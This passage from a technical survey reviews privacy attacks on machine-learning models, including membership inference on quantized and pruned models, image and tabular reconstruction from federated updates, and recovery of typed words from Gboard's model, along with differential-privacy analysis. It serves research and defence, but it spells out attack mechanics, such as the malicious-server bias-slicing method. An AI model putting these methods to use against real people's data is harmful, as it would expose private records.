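Anyone who obtains the finished model can attack it without seeing any client's update. Developers often compress finished models to fit on phones, and several research groups have tested whether this also hides the training data. In most of these experiments, the researchers trained a model in one place on one dataset, so the compression acted on the model's weights rather than on a client's update.

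### How membership inference works

Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. In the simplest attack, the attacker runs a record through the model and guesses that it was in the training data if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. But any competent model classifies an easy image confidently, even if it never trained on it.

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) avoids this problem by setting a separate standard for each example. The attacker trains many "shadow models" on similar data, half with the example in question and half without it, and fits a bell curve to each group's errors on that example. Suppose a scan's error averages 0.2 in models trained with it and 0.8 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the target model's error is 0.3, that value is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely under the first curve as under the second,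 so the scan was probably in the training data. An "offline" version needs less computation and uses only shadow models trained without the example.

Researchers often report an attack's accuracy, the share of its guesses that are right, but this can be misleading. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data. An attack that flags 80% of members and 20% of non-members flags 800 people correctly and 19,800 wrongly. Another attack, which flags 20% of members and 0.1% of non-members, flags 200 people correctly and 99 wrongly. About two thirds of the people the second attack flags are members, but its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members is only about 60%, compared with 80% for the first.

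For this reason, *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) recommends measuring risk by the true-positive rate (the share of members flagged) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members flagged). It adds that this focus on confident identifications fits the "reasonably likely" standard in European data protection law.

The two measures can differ widely. In *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Fu, Li and Wang (2026) ran eight attacks on the same uncompressed ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-100 photographs. The table shows four of them.

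| Attack | What it uses | Accuracy | Members flagged at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-MIA | Confidence in the correct class | 85.2% | 0.7% |
| SAMIA | Confidence, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the class | 87.1% | 2.2% |
| RMIA | A likelihood ratio, as in LiRA but with fewer shadow models | 87.1% | 51.8% |
| WB-P | Confidence and the size of the last layer's gradient | 89.0% | 82.4% |

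At a 1% false-positive rate, C-MIA does worse than flagging people at random, which would catch 1% of members.

The limit that differential privacy (DP) sets on telling two datasets apart also applies to membership inference. In terms of these two rates, record-level (ε, δ)-DP requires

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

If we ignore δ and sampling error, the WB-P result rules out any ε below ln 82.4, or about 4.4, but a failed attack would not set an upper limit on ε.

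### At what precision quantization reduces leakage

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model, usually using a small sample of data to choose how to round them. Quantization-aware training lets the model adapt to the rounding during training. Either can also round the activations, the numbers that pass between layers.

In *Bits for Privacy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025) quantized the weights of ResNet-18 with three post-training methods, AdaRound, BRECQ and OBC, and left the activations at full precision. They attacked the models with LiRA, using 64 shadow models. Their lowest useful setting was 1.58 bits per weight, where each weight takes one of three values (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58).

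At 4 bits, neither accuracy nor leakage changed much. On CIFAR-10, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA flagged 7.9% of training members for a 4-bit AdaRound model and 7.8% for the full-precision model. On CIFAR-100, the share fell from 37.7% at full precision to 22.0% at 2 bits and 0.3% at 1.58 bits. The 1.58-bit model classified 62.4% of test images correctly, a loss of about eight percentage points.

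BRECQ lost less than three points at 1.58 bits on the same data, but its privacy was unpredictable. Across 100 runs, the models fell into two clusters, one of which leaked far more and was also more accurate. A developer releases one model, so the average over many runs may not reflect that model's risk.

On TinyImageNet, a harder task with 200 classes, AdaRound's accuracy fell from 58% to 33% at 1.58 bits. Keeping the last layer at 8 bits reduced the drop to 5.6 points but made the model leak more. At 2 bits, the full version of LiRA still flagged 9.8% of members with AdaRound and 13.1% with OBC, but the offline attack flagged almost none and would have made the models look safe if used alone.

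The full attack may not have been as strong as possible either. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the attacker also quantized the shadow models. If not, the attacker judged quantized models by the behaviour of unquantized ones, and some of the protection at 1.58 bits could come from that mismatch.

Fu and colleagues tested six quantizers on weights and activations, at 2 to 8 bits. At 8 bits, the attacks on ResNet-18 worked as well as they did before quantization. The next table shows the results of the WB-P attack on models that PyTorch's own quantizer reduced to 4 bits.

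| Data and model | Attack accuracy, full precision | Attack accuracy, 4 bits | Members flagged at 1% false positives, full precision | Members flagged, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, ResNet-18 | 89.0% | 84.3% | 82.4% | 69.2% |
| CINIC-10 photographs, MobileNetV2 | 79.0% | 55.0% | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| Texas hospital records, five-layer network | 78.9% | 75.4% | 14.1% | 11.9% |
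| Location check-ins, five-layer network | 80.8% | 77.4% | 18.0% | 12.9% |

Fu and colleagues single out MobileNetV2 as the exception where 4-bit quantization brought attacks close to guessing. They found that quantization had pushed the model's outputs for members and non-members closer together. But the attack still flagged 5.2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, about five times what guessing would achieve. Quantization halved the number of members the attack identified with confidence, although the attack's near-chance accuracy suggests that quantization protected nearly everyone.

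BSQ, a quantizer that varies precision across weights, reduced leakage on ResNet-18 much more than the other five. WB-P still flagged 35.3% of members, compared with 69 to 81% for the others at 4 bits.

At 2 bits, most attacks on ResNet-18 performed close to chance, but the models had nearly stopped working. With two of the quantizers, accuracy fell to about 1%, which is chance level for 100 classes. Fu and colleagues measured accuracy on the training images, so it doesn't directly show how the models did on new ones, but a model that fails on its training data is useless. Zhang and colleagues found that 2-bit BRECQ models lost only 0.4 points of accuracy on the same dataset. The most obvious difference is that they rounded only the weights. Bit width is therefore a poor guide to either accuracy or privacy unless one also knows what was rounded and how.

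### An estimate that doesn't depend on an attack

*An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models* (Aubinais, Formont and colleagues, 2026) defines security against the best possible membership inference attack rather than a particular one. The scale runs from 0, where some attack is almost perfect, to 1, where no attack beats guessing.

Quantization leaves a finite number of possible models. If one of them is clearly better than the rest, almost any training set from the same population leads to it, and the choice reveals little about who was in the set. If several are nearly as good, a few examples can tip the balance. The indicator measures how clear the choice is:

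r = ½ · min over k of (average loss of model k − average loss of the best model)² / (variance of the difference between their losses).

For example, suppose the best model has an average loss of 0.50 and the second-best has 0.52, and the difference between their losses on single examples has a standard deviation of 0.2. Then r = ½ × (0.02/0.2)² = 0.005. By the theorem, for large training sets of size n, the shortfall from perfect security shrinks at least about as fast as e^(−nr). With n = 1,000, that factor is e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the gap between the best two models shrinks as n grows, but more slowly than 1/√n.

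Computing r exactly would require checking every possible quantized model, so Aubinais and colleagues quantize checkpoints saved during training and compare those. If the checkpoints missed a close competitor, the estimate would be too optimistic. On small synthetic problems, the estimates still ranked quantizers much as a trained attack did, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. The rankings also agreed with offline LiRA on language models the researchers had fine-tuned to describe and generate molecules.

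In tests on predicting molecular properties, Aubinais and colleagues found that quantization at 2 bits or more preserved the model's performance but did not improve security, while quantization at 1.58 bits improved security and lowered the performance score by about 10%. Their security indicator is more useful for ranking quantizers than for setting an acceptable level of risk. It averages over people drawn from a population, and they note that a procedure can approach perfect security by this definition without satisfying DP.

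### Whether pruning lowers or raises leakage

Studies of pruned models disagree more clearly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Against Membership Inference Attack* that a pruned network has less capacity to memorise its training data. They report that their pruning algorithm lowers attack accuracy by up to 13.6% while keeping task accuracy competitive.

*GECKO* (2020) tested membership inference on pruned models before and after retraining. On three datasets, removing weights lowered the accuracy of both the attack and the model. Developers normally restore the model's accuracy by retraining the remaining weights on the same data, but after this retraining, the attack did better than on the original model.

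The largest study, *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning* (Yuan and Zhang, 2022), also found that membership inference usually worked better on a pruned model than on the original when the two were about equally accurate. It examined 255 pruned models, with 50 to 90% of the weights removed and the rest retrained. Yuan and Zhang think this is because retraining exposes the model to the training examples for longer, and the smaller network has to fit them more closely. Attackers who didn't know how the developer had pruned the model did almost as well as those who knew.

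However, in their main comparison, Yuan and Zhang attacked the pruned models with SAMIA, which they had designed for pruned networks, and the original models with a simple confidence threshold. Some of the increase could therefore come from the stronger attack. They also ran each experiment only once and reported attack accuracy but not performance at a low false-positive rate. Their direct measurements of the confidence gap between members and non-members are better evidence, because they don't depend on the attack. Pruning and retraining widened this gap in most settings.

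*CompLeak* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later ran the same attacks on original and pruned versions of a VGG16 network trained on Mini-ImageNet photographs. SAMIA's accuracy was 61.9% on the original, 61.7% after removing 60% of the weights, and 59.7% after removing 90%. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the stronger RMIA attack identified 3.4% of members of the original model and 2.3% of members of the 90% pruned model. Pruning reduced leakage modestly at best, and only when it was heavy. Every pruned model had been retrained, so retraining doesn't always increase the risk. But none of these results supports treating a pruned model as private.

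### Holding the original and the compressed model

Companies often publish several sizes of the same model. Li and colleagues found that an attacker who can query two versions learns far more about membership than either version reveals alone, because compression changes the model's answers more for members than for non-members.

Their attack sends the same example to both models and joins the two lists of class probabilities. A classifier trained on shadow versions of both models then decides whether the example is a member. The table gives results for VGG16, using RMIA against single models and the new attack against pairs.

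| What the attacker can query | Attack accuracy | Members flagged at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 3.4% |
| 8-bit version | 66.4% | 3.2% |
| 90% pruned version | 64.6% | 2.3% |
| Original and 90% pruned version | 79.8% | 25.5% |
| Original and 60% pruned version | 84.1% | 39.0% |
| Original and 8-bit version | 91.1% | 81.0% |

The classifier alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the same type of classifier flagged only 1.6% of members when it used the original model's probabilities. However, the attack assumes that the attacker has data from the same distribution as the training set and knows the model's architecture and how the developer compressed it.

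The 8-bit version adds a lot to the attack even though it hardly differs from the original. An attacker who has the original weights learns nothing new from a version made by rounding them without using the data again, since the attacker could do the rounding too. But Li and colleagues' attacker sees only outputs, and their 8-bit model came from quantization-aware training, which uses the training data again. This makes the 8-bit model a second release from the same data, and under DP the privacy losses of the two releases add up.

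Federated learning can create this situation when the server sends a full model to powerful devices and a pruned or quantized one to weaker devices. Two participants who received different versions can carry out the same attack by comparing them.

### Recovering faces, palms and irises

Model inversion uses a finished model to produce an image that represents one of its classes. If each class is a person, as in face recognition, the result may reveal what that person looks like without matching any particular training photograph. Gradient inversion instead tries to recover the actual examples behind an update.

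Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, attacked models that recognise faces, palmprints and irises. They count a recovered image as a strict success if both the target model and an independent model identify it as the intended person. On palmprints, quantizing a ResNet-50 to 4 bits reduced one attack's strict success rate from 54% to 26% and recognition accuracy from 99.0% to 96.6%.

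Liu and Zhu achieved this reduction, with a small loss of accuracy, by using a quantizer designed for privacy rather than ordinary 4-bit rounding. It gives more bits to the layers that matter most for recognition. While restoring accuracy, it also penalises changes that would push the classes further apart, because greater separation could help an attacker. The attack still succeeded for about one person in four. On iris images, a different attack had a strict success rate of 63% against a 4.5-bit model.

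Some older attacks use the model's gradient to improve an image step by step. They fail against quantized models because rounding makes that gradient zero or unavailable, as Liu and Zhu found with 8-bit models. The model may still contain the private information, so they concentrated on attacks that need only its predictions.

Liu and Zhu also explain why the data processing inequality gives less assurance for models than for messages. Rounding a model's weights changes how it computes its predictions. The new predictions aren't a function of the old ones, so they could reveal more. For the palmprint model, the estimated information that the predicted class gave about the input hardly changed at 6 or 8 bits. At 4 bits, it fell from 3.77 nats to 3.25 when only the weights were rounded, and to 2.66 when the activations were rounded as well.

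### Stochastic quantization and Rényi differential privacy

In *The Effect of Quantization in Federated Learning*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested membership inference on models trained with quantized client updates. Each client clipped its update, added Gaussian noise, then rounded each entry at random to one of k levels.

The analysis uses Rényi DP, a variant based on the Rényi divergence between the output distributions P and Q of neighbouring datasets:

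D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where E_Q is the average over outputs drawn from Q. The procedure satisfies (α, ε)-Rényi DP if this divergence is at most ε for every neighbouring pair. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes the average logarithm of P/Q over outputs drawn from P. At infinite α, as noted earlier, it gives the ordinary ε with δ = 0. The variant is popular because Gaussian noise has a simple formula, αC²/(2σ²) for two updates at distance C, and because the values for successive rounds add up at any fixed α.

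Rounding comes after the noise, so it can't weaken the guarantee, by the post-processing property. Kang and colleagues show that it strengthens the guarantee for a single entry, and more so with fewer levels. For example, if an entry is clipped to between −0.5 and 0.5, the noise has σ = 1, and the two levels are −1 and 1, the largest permitted entry produces a 1 about 66.6% of the time and the smallest about 33.4%. The divergence at α = 1 is then 0.23, compared with 0.5 for the noise alone. At infinite α it is 0.69, while for the noise alone it is infinite.

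The noise is necessary with more than two levels, because stochastic rounding alone then does not satisfy DP for the reasons given earlier. With two levels, both lie outside the clipped range, so the quantizer works like the private sign compressors and has ε = ln 3 (about 1.10) per entry even without noise.

In the experiments, 100 clients trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 rounds. The offline LiRA attack was less accurate against models trained with quantized updates, and fewer quantization levels usually meant less leakage. But fewer levels also reduced the model's classification accuracy, so at least part of the protection may come from the model learning less. The experiments measured only the attack's overall accuracy.

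Kang and colleagues state that their main noise setting, with a variance of 0.03, gives ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for a client's entire data before quantization. This guarantee can't hold against a server that reads each message, because two clipped updates can be a distance of 1 apart and the standard deviation of the noise is only 0.17. For one such message, ε = 5 requires a δ of about 0.97.

### From finished models to updates

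In the comparison of top-k and PowerSGD described earlier, compression hindered reconstruction but barely affected most of the membership tests. The researchers concluded that membership inference may not reliably measure privacy in distributed learning. Another explanation is that the two attacks measure different things. A model can learn its training data just as well from compressed updates as from full ones, and if it does, its confidence will still reveal which records it was trained on.

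Anything that leaks from a finished model also leaks to the server, because the server has that model too, even with secure aggregation. Compressing the model after training, for example by reducing its weights to 1.58 bits, may limit what recipients of the compressed model learn, but it does not protect against the server, which still has the original and whatever the clients sent. An attack on a finished model can reveal that someone's scan was in the pooled data. The server may also be able to attack a single update, which can reveal which hospital held the scan.

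The results on pruning are relevant to federated learning because clients usually continue to train a pruned model on the same data, much like the retraining in the studies of finished models. The thresholds for quantization are harder to transfer. A client can send one bit per entry in each round while the model's weights remain precise, because small steps accumulate. After 1,000 steps of equal size, each up or down, a weight can have any of 1,001 values, which takes about 10 bits to record. A model trained on one-bit updates can therefore have weights much more precise than those for which these studies found any protection.

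## How far the attacks succeed in realistic federated systems

Reconstruction experiments often give the server an exact gradient from a few small images, computed on a model that has barely begun to train. Real clients usually take many training steps on more data before sending an update. Several research groups therefore argue that reconstruction is much harder in practice than the published reconstructions suggest. They have good evidence for this in the case of photographs and an honest-but-curious server. But most of their attacks failed on uncompressed updates, so compression can't explain those failures.

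### Photographs and an honest-but-curious server

Du and colleagues first fixed the client's data at four CIFAR-10 images and increased the number of local steps. For one standard attack, the LPIPS score (lower means a closer copy) rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. They treat images that score above 0.1 as unrecognisable, so two steps were enough to pass their threshold. That threshold is debatable because Huang and colleagues still recognised images in a test with an average score of 0.35, although scores computed with different networks aren't strictly comparable.

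In a second test, the client took one step on each of several batches of four images. With ten batches, the score reached 0.145. But ten batches contain 40 images, so this test does not separate the effect of more steps from that of more data. When the client took a single step on all its images, the score was 0.093 for 20 images and 0.117 for 50. If the two tests are comparable, most of the protection came from having more images.

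The attacks were also less effective on larger images, and worked well only when the images were smaller than 64 × 64 pixels and there were fewer than about 30 of them. Reconstructions of clocks showed the outline but not the time.

The stage of training also mattered. Du and colleagues attacked nine image classifiers over 100 rounds, and for one of them, VGG-11, the PSNR stayed below 10 decibels after about 15 rounds. Guo and colleagues explain that a well-trained model produces similar gradients for different images, which makes it hard to tell the right image from a wrong one. This protection is limited because a client that took part in the early rounds has already sent the more revealing updates, often computed from the same data.

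Guo and colleagues also found that network design can matter more than batch size. Their attack did worse on a single image with ResNet-50 than on a batch of 64 with the smaller ResNet-18. Shared labels also weakened the attack, lowering the PSNR for a batch of four CIFAR-10 images from 22.0 decibels when all the labels differed to 14.0 when all were the same.

Their results on local training are harder to interpret. They compared a server that could simulate the client's training, because it had the client's learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, with one that treated the whole update as a single gradient. The table gives the SSIM (higher means a closer copy) for CIFAR-100 images and batches of 16.

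| Local epochs | Server simulates the training | Server treats the update as one gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that federated averaging itself resists these attacks, since even the better reconstructions were poor. But when the server knew the settings, the attack was no harder after five epochs than after one. Du and colleagues found almost no benefit from knowing the settings, so the evidence is mixed. They also consider the settings normally unavailable to the server. However, the company that runs the server often writes the client's software too, as Google does for its keyboard, in which case it knows the settings.

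Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, made the attacking server's task about as easy as possible. In most tests, the client took one training step on one image, and the server knew the label. On ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, only one of five modern networks, Swin-T, leaked recognisable structure, with a structural similarity (SSIM) score of 0.39. When the batch held two images, the score fell to 0.11 and the reconstruction was just noise. The attacks also failed against three object detectors, which locate and label things in a scene, when clients trained them in the usual way.

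The attack's success depended a lot on normalization, the step that rescales numbers inside a network. The standard ResNet-18 resisted the attack when batch normalization used averages computed from the client's current images, as it does in ordinary training, but became vulnerable when the client used fixed averages instead.

To find out why attacks failed, Valadi and colleagues moved step by step from random noise towards the real image, checking whether each step improved the gradient match more than the best of ten random steps of equal size. For the detector YOLOv8-nano, the best random step won 97% of the time, so a search that starts from noise has almost nothing to guide it. This is better evidence of resistance than a failed attack alone. However, on CIFAR-10, the transformer ViT-B/16 resisted attack even though random steps won only 9% of the time, so the method doesn't explain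 every failure.

Valadi and colleagues used one target image per setting and excluded attackers with a trained model of what photographs look like. They warn that the small networks and low-resolution images common in medical imaging resemble the configurations they found vulnerable.

### How much of the safety comes from compression

Guo et al. and Valadi et al. attacked uncompressed updates, so their results reflect the data, the network and the training rather than compression. Du et al. tested compression, but separately from local training steps. The client they attacked had ten images and took one step, while the other 99 clients had 500 images each. With 2-bit quantization, ResNet-18 resisted the attacks on CIFAR-100 and lost at most 5% in accuracy.

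They also tried ROG, an attack Yue and colleagues had used to reconstruct photographs from compressed updates. The table shows its LPIPS scores. Du and colleagues report that clipping had almost no effect on attacks in general, so the clipped updates can serve as a rough baseline.

| Model and data | Clipped | Quantized | Sparsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.177 | 0.155 | 0.182 |
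| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.114 |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 0.112 | 0.168 | 0.124 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.045 | 0.182 | 0.091 |

In the first row, ROG did badly whatever the client did to the update, so compression explains little of its failure. On CIFAR-100, both kinds of compression raised the score by a factor of roughly two or more. But the sparsified Swin update scored 0.091, which still counts as a leak under Du and colleagues' threshold.

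Du and colleagues say their results differ from those of Yue and colleagues because their own setting was more practical. In one respect that setting was easier for the attacker, with one step on ten small images, compared with five steps on 16 larger ones in Yue and colleagues' tests. The difference in networks is a likelier explanation, since Yue and colleagues ran their compression tests on a small LeNet. Du and colleagues also describe no attack that compresses the dummy gradient to match the client's message, although *Learning to Invert*, a 2022 paper on adaptive attacks, recommends an attacker trained against the defence as a simple baseline.

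None of these three feasibility studies varied compression, batch size and local steps together. The sparsification experiment by Huang and colleagues separates the effects of compression and batch size. In the LPIPS scores given earlier, increasing the batch from one image to 32 added 0.26, while dropping 90% of the entries added 0.16 for a single image and 0.07 for the batch of 32.

Compression and large batches might still reinforce each other at higher compression levels. Du and colleagues argue that different batches can produce the same gradient if a batch contains more numbers than the gradient. A ResNet-18 gradient has roughly 11 million entries, which is the number of pixel values in about 3,600 CIFAR-10 images. If the client sends only 1% of the entries, the equivalent is 36 images, so a batch of 64 would contain more numbers than the client sends. Even then, knowledge of what photographs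 look like could help the attacker choose among the possible batches.

A smaller message can also be easier to attack. Du and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet by matching only the gradient of one early block, which holds 2.27% of the model's weights. The reconstructed image was closer to the original than with the full gradient (LPIPS of 0.088 rather than 0.205), because the smaller gradient was easier to match. The share of entries a client withholds is therefore a poor measure of its privacy.

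### A server that tampers with the model

Large batches give little protection against a malicious server. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that inserts a specially designed layer with 1,000 neurons at the front of the model. When each batch held 64 images, it recovered 60 of them for CIFAR-10 and 61 for ImageNet.

All three feasibility studies exclude such attacks because clients can detect them. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check of the model's weights before local training and concludes that, with suitable detection, these attacks don't seriously threaten practical systems. But a client whose software comes from the server's operator may not be able to insist on such a check.

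Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, attacked tabular data, such as income records, with a method that lets the server verify its results. A false row of numbers may look as plausible as a real one, whereas an attacker can usually see whether a reconstructed photograph makes sense. Some researchers took this difference as a sign that tabular data is safer.

The malicious server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so that two neighbouring biases enclose a slice of the data. After rescaling, the server subtracts one neuron's gradient from the next, which leaves only the contribution of the records in that slice. If the slice contains just one record, the division used by earlier attacks recovers it exactly.

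To check that a slice contains only one record, the server randomly changes the model's last layer and examines the slice again in the next round. Suppose the slice first contributes (3, 4). If it contains one record, it will next contribute a multiple of (3, 4), such as (6, 8). But if (3, 4) was the sum of two records, (2, 1) and (1, 3), the weights of the two records would almost certainly change by different factors. With new weights of 1 and 2, the slice would contribute (4, 7), which isn't a multiple of (3, 4), so the server would divide the slice further.

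Diana and colleagues tested this on a client with 2,048 census records that took one training step per round on all of them. The server recovered every record within 11 rounds and could certify them all in the twelfth. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even when the attacker knew how close together the records were. After four rounds, the earlier attack had recovered nearly 1,000 records but had also produced about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell them apart.

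Local training weakened the attack but did not stop it. With 1,024 records in batches of 128, the server correctly recovered 560 over 30 rounds with one local epoch per round, and about 259 with five (40 steps). In most settings, up to about a fifth of the recovered records were false. The learning rate was only 0.0001, so the weights moved little between steps, which probably helped the attacker.

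Compression might do more against this attack, because the server relies on precise subtraction. Even at double precision, numerical errors kept it from fully recovering a dataset of motion-sensor readings. Coarse rounding would probably break the certificate in its present form, though Diana and colleagues leave tests against privacy defences to future work. Attacks designed to tolerate imprecise measurements, such as ARES, may be harder to disrupt.

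The method also has practical limits. A client that inspected the model would find 1,000 neurons with identical weights. The attack works only if the client uses the same records for about a dozen rounds, which is more plausible for a hospital or bank than for a phone that takes part occasionally.

### Google's keyboard

Text can be easy to recover even for an honest-but-curious server. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, extracted the next-word model from Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android, and trained it on ordinary text messages to simulate users' updates. The model chooses from a dictionary of 9,502 words, and its last layer has one bias for each. The gradient for the bias of word k is

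Σₜ pₜ,ₖ − nₖ,

where pₜ,ₖ is the probability the model gave that word at position t, and nₖ is how often the user typed it. Suppose a text has 256 words and the model gives a certain word an average probability of 0.001. If the user never typed it, the gradient is 0.256. If the user typed it once, the gradient is −0.744. The server can therefore recognise most typed words by the sign alone.

Suliman and Leith tested clients holding 16 to 256 short sentences. Word recovery stayed high, and neither smaller batches nor more epochs made much difference. To find the word order, they had the updated model build sentences from the recovered words and kept those whose probability had risen most during local training. More epochs improved this step because the model learned the user's sentences more closely. In attacks on photographs, extra local training had hindered the attacker or made little difference.

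The formula suggests that ordinary compression would be a poor defence here. Sign compression of a one-step update would still send the signs that the attack needs. Top-k would tend to keep the entries for typed words because they are larger than those for most other words.

These experiments show what an honest-but-curious server could have learned, not that Google read anyone's messages. According to Suliman and Leith, Gboard did not use secure aggregation at the time. That has since changed. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Google researchers describe a system that combines secure aggregation with differential privacy (DP). They report that all Gboard's neural next-word models had DP guarantees and that future launches of its neural language models would require them.

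In a Google white paper from the same year, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues describe federated learning, secure aggregation and DP as the technologies that protect Gboard's users. They expect trusted execution environments, which isolate a computation from the rest of the machine it runs on, to play a larger role. They don't include compression among the privacy technologies they introduce, although Google researchers had worked on compressed updates since 2016.

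### Why a failed attack is not a guarantee

Du and colleagues justify using average scores by arguing that images in the same batch are usually recovered about equally well, but their own results include exceptions. With batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images, an attack that used a pretrained image generator had an average LPIPS of 0.132, which they would count as safe. Yet in 8.75% of trials, it recovered at least one image well enough to count as a leak.

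Small samples leave further uncertainty. If an attack fails on all of 64 randomly chosen images, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the attack would succeed against 46,000 of a million clients with one image each.

Later attacks have also succeeded where earlier ones failed. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues found published attacks impractical when clients updated their batch-normalization averages during training, then presented one that worked in that setting. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that newer attacks also exploit leakage that accumulates over several rounds.

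Valadi and colleagues found another way to improve on earlier attacks. When a client shares its running averages, these usually combine 90% of the server's old value with 10% of the value from the client's current batch. The server can undo the mixing:

client's value = 10 × new average − 9 × old average.

If the average rises from 2.0 to 2.1, the client's own value was 3.0. This calculation needs only information that earlier attackers already had, and it improved the reconstructions.

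Even the precision of the attacker's arithmetic can change the outcome. When the client used fixed averages with YOLOv8-nano, Valadi and colleagues recovered faint but visible structure at double precision and only a uniform image at single precision, with the client's data and training unchanged.

Regulators may have to judge these risks before anyone has tested the system. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023 the Swedish privacy authority concluded that attackers might be able to reconstruct patient data from the model weights, and the providers did not extend the project. Valadi and colleagues cite the case to show the consequences of misjudging the risk. But the project used tables of patient data, so the authority could not have used failed attacks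 on photographs to decide whether the weights exposed that data.

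## What compression adds when noise or secure aggregation is also used

A client that already adds noise for differential privacy (DP) might need less of it if it sends fewer numbers. This claim is more modest than the earlier ones because the privacy guarantee still comes from the noise. Compression could also reduce the overhead of secure aggregation, although many common compressors don't work with it.

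### How sending fewer entries reduces the noise

Fed-SPA, the method in *Federated Learning with Sparsification-Amplified Privacy and Adaptive Optimization*, combines rand-k with Gaussian noise to protect individual records from an honest-but-curious server. At the start of each round, a client picks a fraction p of the model's coordinates at random. At every local step, it adds noise to the gradient entries at those coordinates and ignores the rest. Because the coordinates are chosen at random, only the values need noise.

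The noise must hide the largest change that replacing one training example can cause. The proof assumes that no entry of any example's gradient exceeds G/√d in absolute value, where d is the number of weights. Take d = 1,000,000, G = 1 and batches of 10. Each entry is then at most 0.001, and replacing an example changes each entry of the batch average by at most 0.0002. If the client keeps every entry, the total change can have length

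0.0002 × √1,000,000 = 0.2.

If it keeps 4% of them, the limit is 0.0002 × √40,000 = 0.04, so a fifth of the noise gives the same ε.

For the whole of training, the theorem gives

ε = 7q²Iτα · pG²/(B²σ²) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1),

where q is the share of the client's records in each batch, B the batch size, I the number of rounds the client joins, τ the number of local steps per round and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The client chooses α, within a permitted range, to make ε as small as possible. Only the ratio p/σ² matters, so σ can shrink in proportion to √p. Alternatively, the client can keep σ fixed and get a smaller ε. With δ = 10⁻³ and a first term of 0.1α, the best ε is about 1.76, and cutting p to a quarter lowers it to about 0.86.

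The constant 7 should be 14, because the proof understates the squared change by a factor of two. With this correction, the same formula turns a reported ε of 1 into about 1.4. The correction does not affect the dependence on p, but that dependence requires a limit on each entry. Clipping usually limits only the length of the whole gradient, and two clipped gradients could differ solely in the entries the client sends. Random selection would then not reduce the largest possible change.

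A smaller σ also doesn't make the update more accurate. To keep the average correct, the client multiplies the entries it sends by 1/p, which magnifies their noise too. In the example, the noise's standard deviation is cut to a fifth and then multiplied by 25, which makes it five times the original and the variance 25 times the original. The client sends each entry in only 4% of rounds, so the noise variance per entry averages 25 × 0.04 = 1 times what it would be without sparsification. The improvement in the convergence proof comes from omitting the factor 1/p from the noise.

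Dropping entries also adds an error with an expected squared length of (1/p − 1)‖g‖². When the noise is much longer than the gradient g, this error hardly matters. The client can then send 25 times fewer numbers with almost no loss of accuracy, which saves bandwidth but doesn't improve privacy.

The experiments fit this picture. The table shows Fed-SPA's best accuracy during training at a reported ε of 1.

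| Entries sent | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.65% | 63.0% |
| 10% | 92.16% | 63.28% |
| 40% | 94.84% | 64.36% |
| 100% | 94.70% | 62.06% |

At its best setting, sparsification added 0.14 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST and 2.3 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary noisy training reached 91.41% on MNIST and 61.13% on CIFAR-10, so most of Fed-SPA's advantage on MNIST came from its other component, an adaptive learning rate on the server. The privacy guarantee is also weaker than a reader might assume from ε = 1, because each client had 500 or 600 training images and δ was 10⁻³, not far below one divided by that number.

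### Why the order of noise and compression matters

A client that adds enough noise first can then compress its update in any way without weakening the differential privacy guarantee, by the post-processing property. Li, Zhao and colleagues prefer this order in *SoteriaFL* because it works with any compressor and any privacy mechanism. Compressing first takes more care. For example, if a client rounds its update to a few levels and then adds Gaussian noise, the values no longer fall on those levels and the saving in bandwidth is lost.

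Adding noise before compression also makes error feedback safe. If the client stores only the parts of the noisy update that compression left out, the DP guarantee already covers them, so sending them later causes no further privacy loss.

The disadvantage is that the compressor's input is mostly noise. With the σ of about 9.7 calculated earlier for the six-number update, top-2 would select its two positions almost at random.

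Applying top-k first would keep the useful entries, but their positions depend on the data. In the update (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6, 0.05, 0.4), top-2 picks positions 1 and 4. If replacing one training example changes −0.6 to −0.35, top-2 picks positions 1 and 6 instead. However much noise the client adds to the two values, the server can tell from the positions which of the two datasets the client has, so the guarantee fails with δ = 1.

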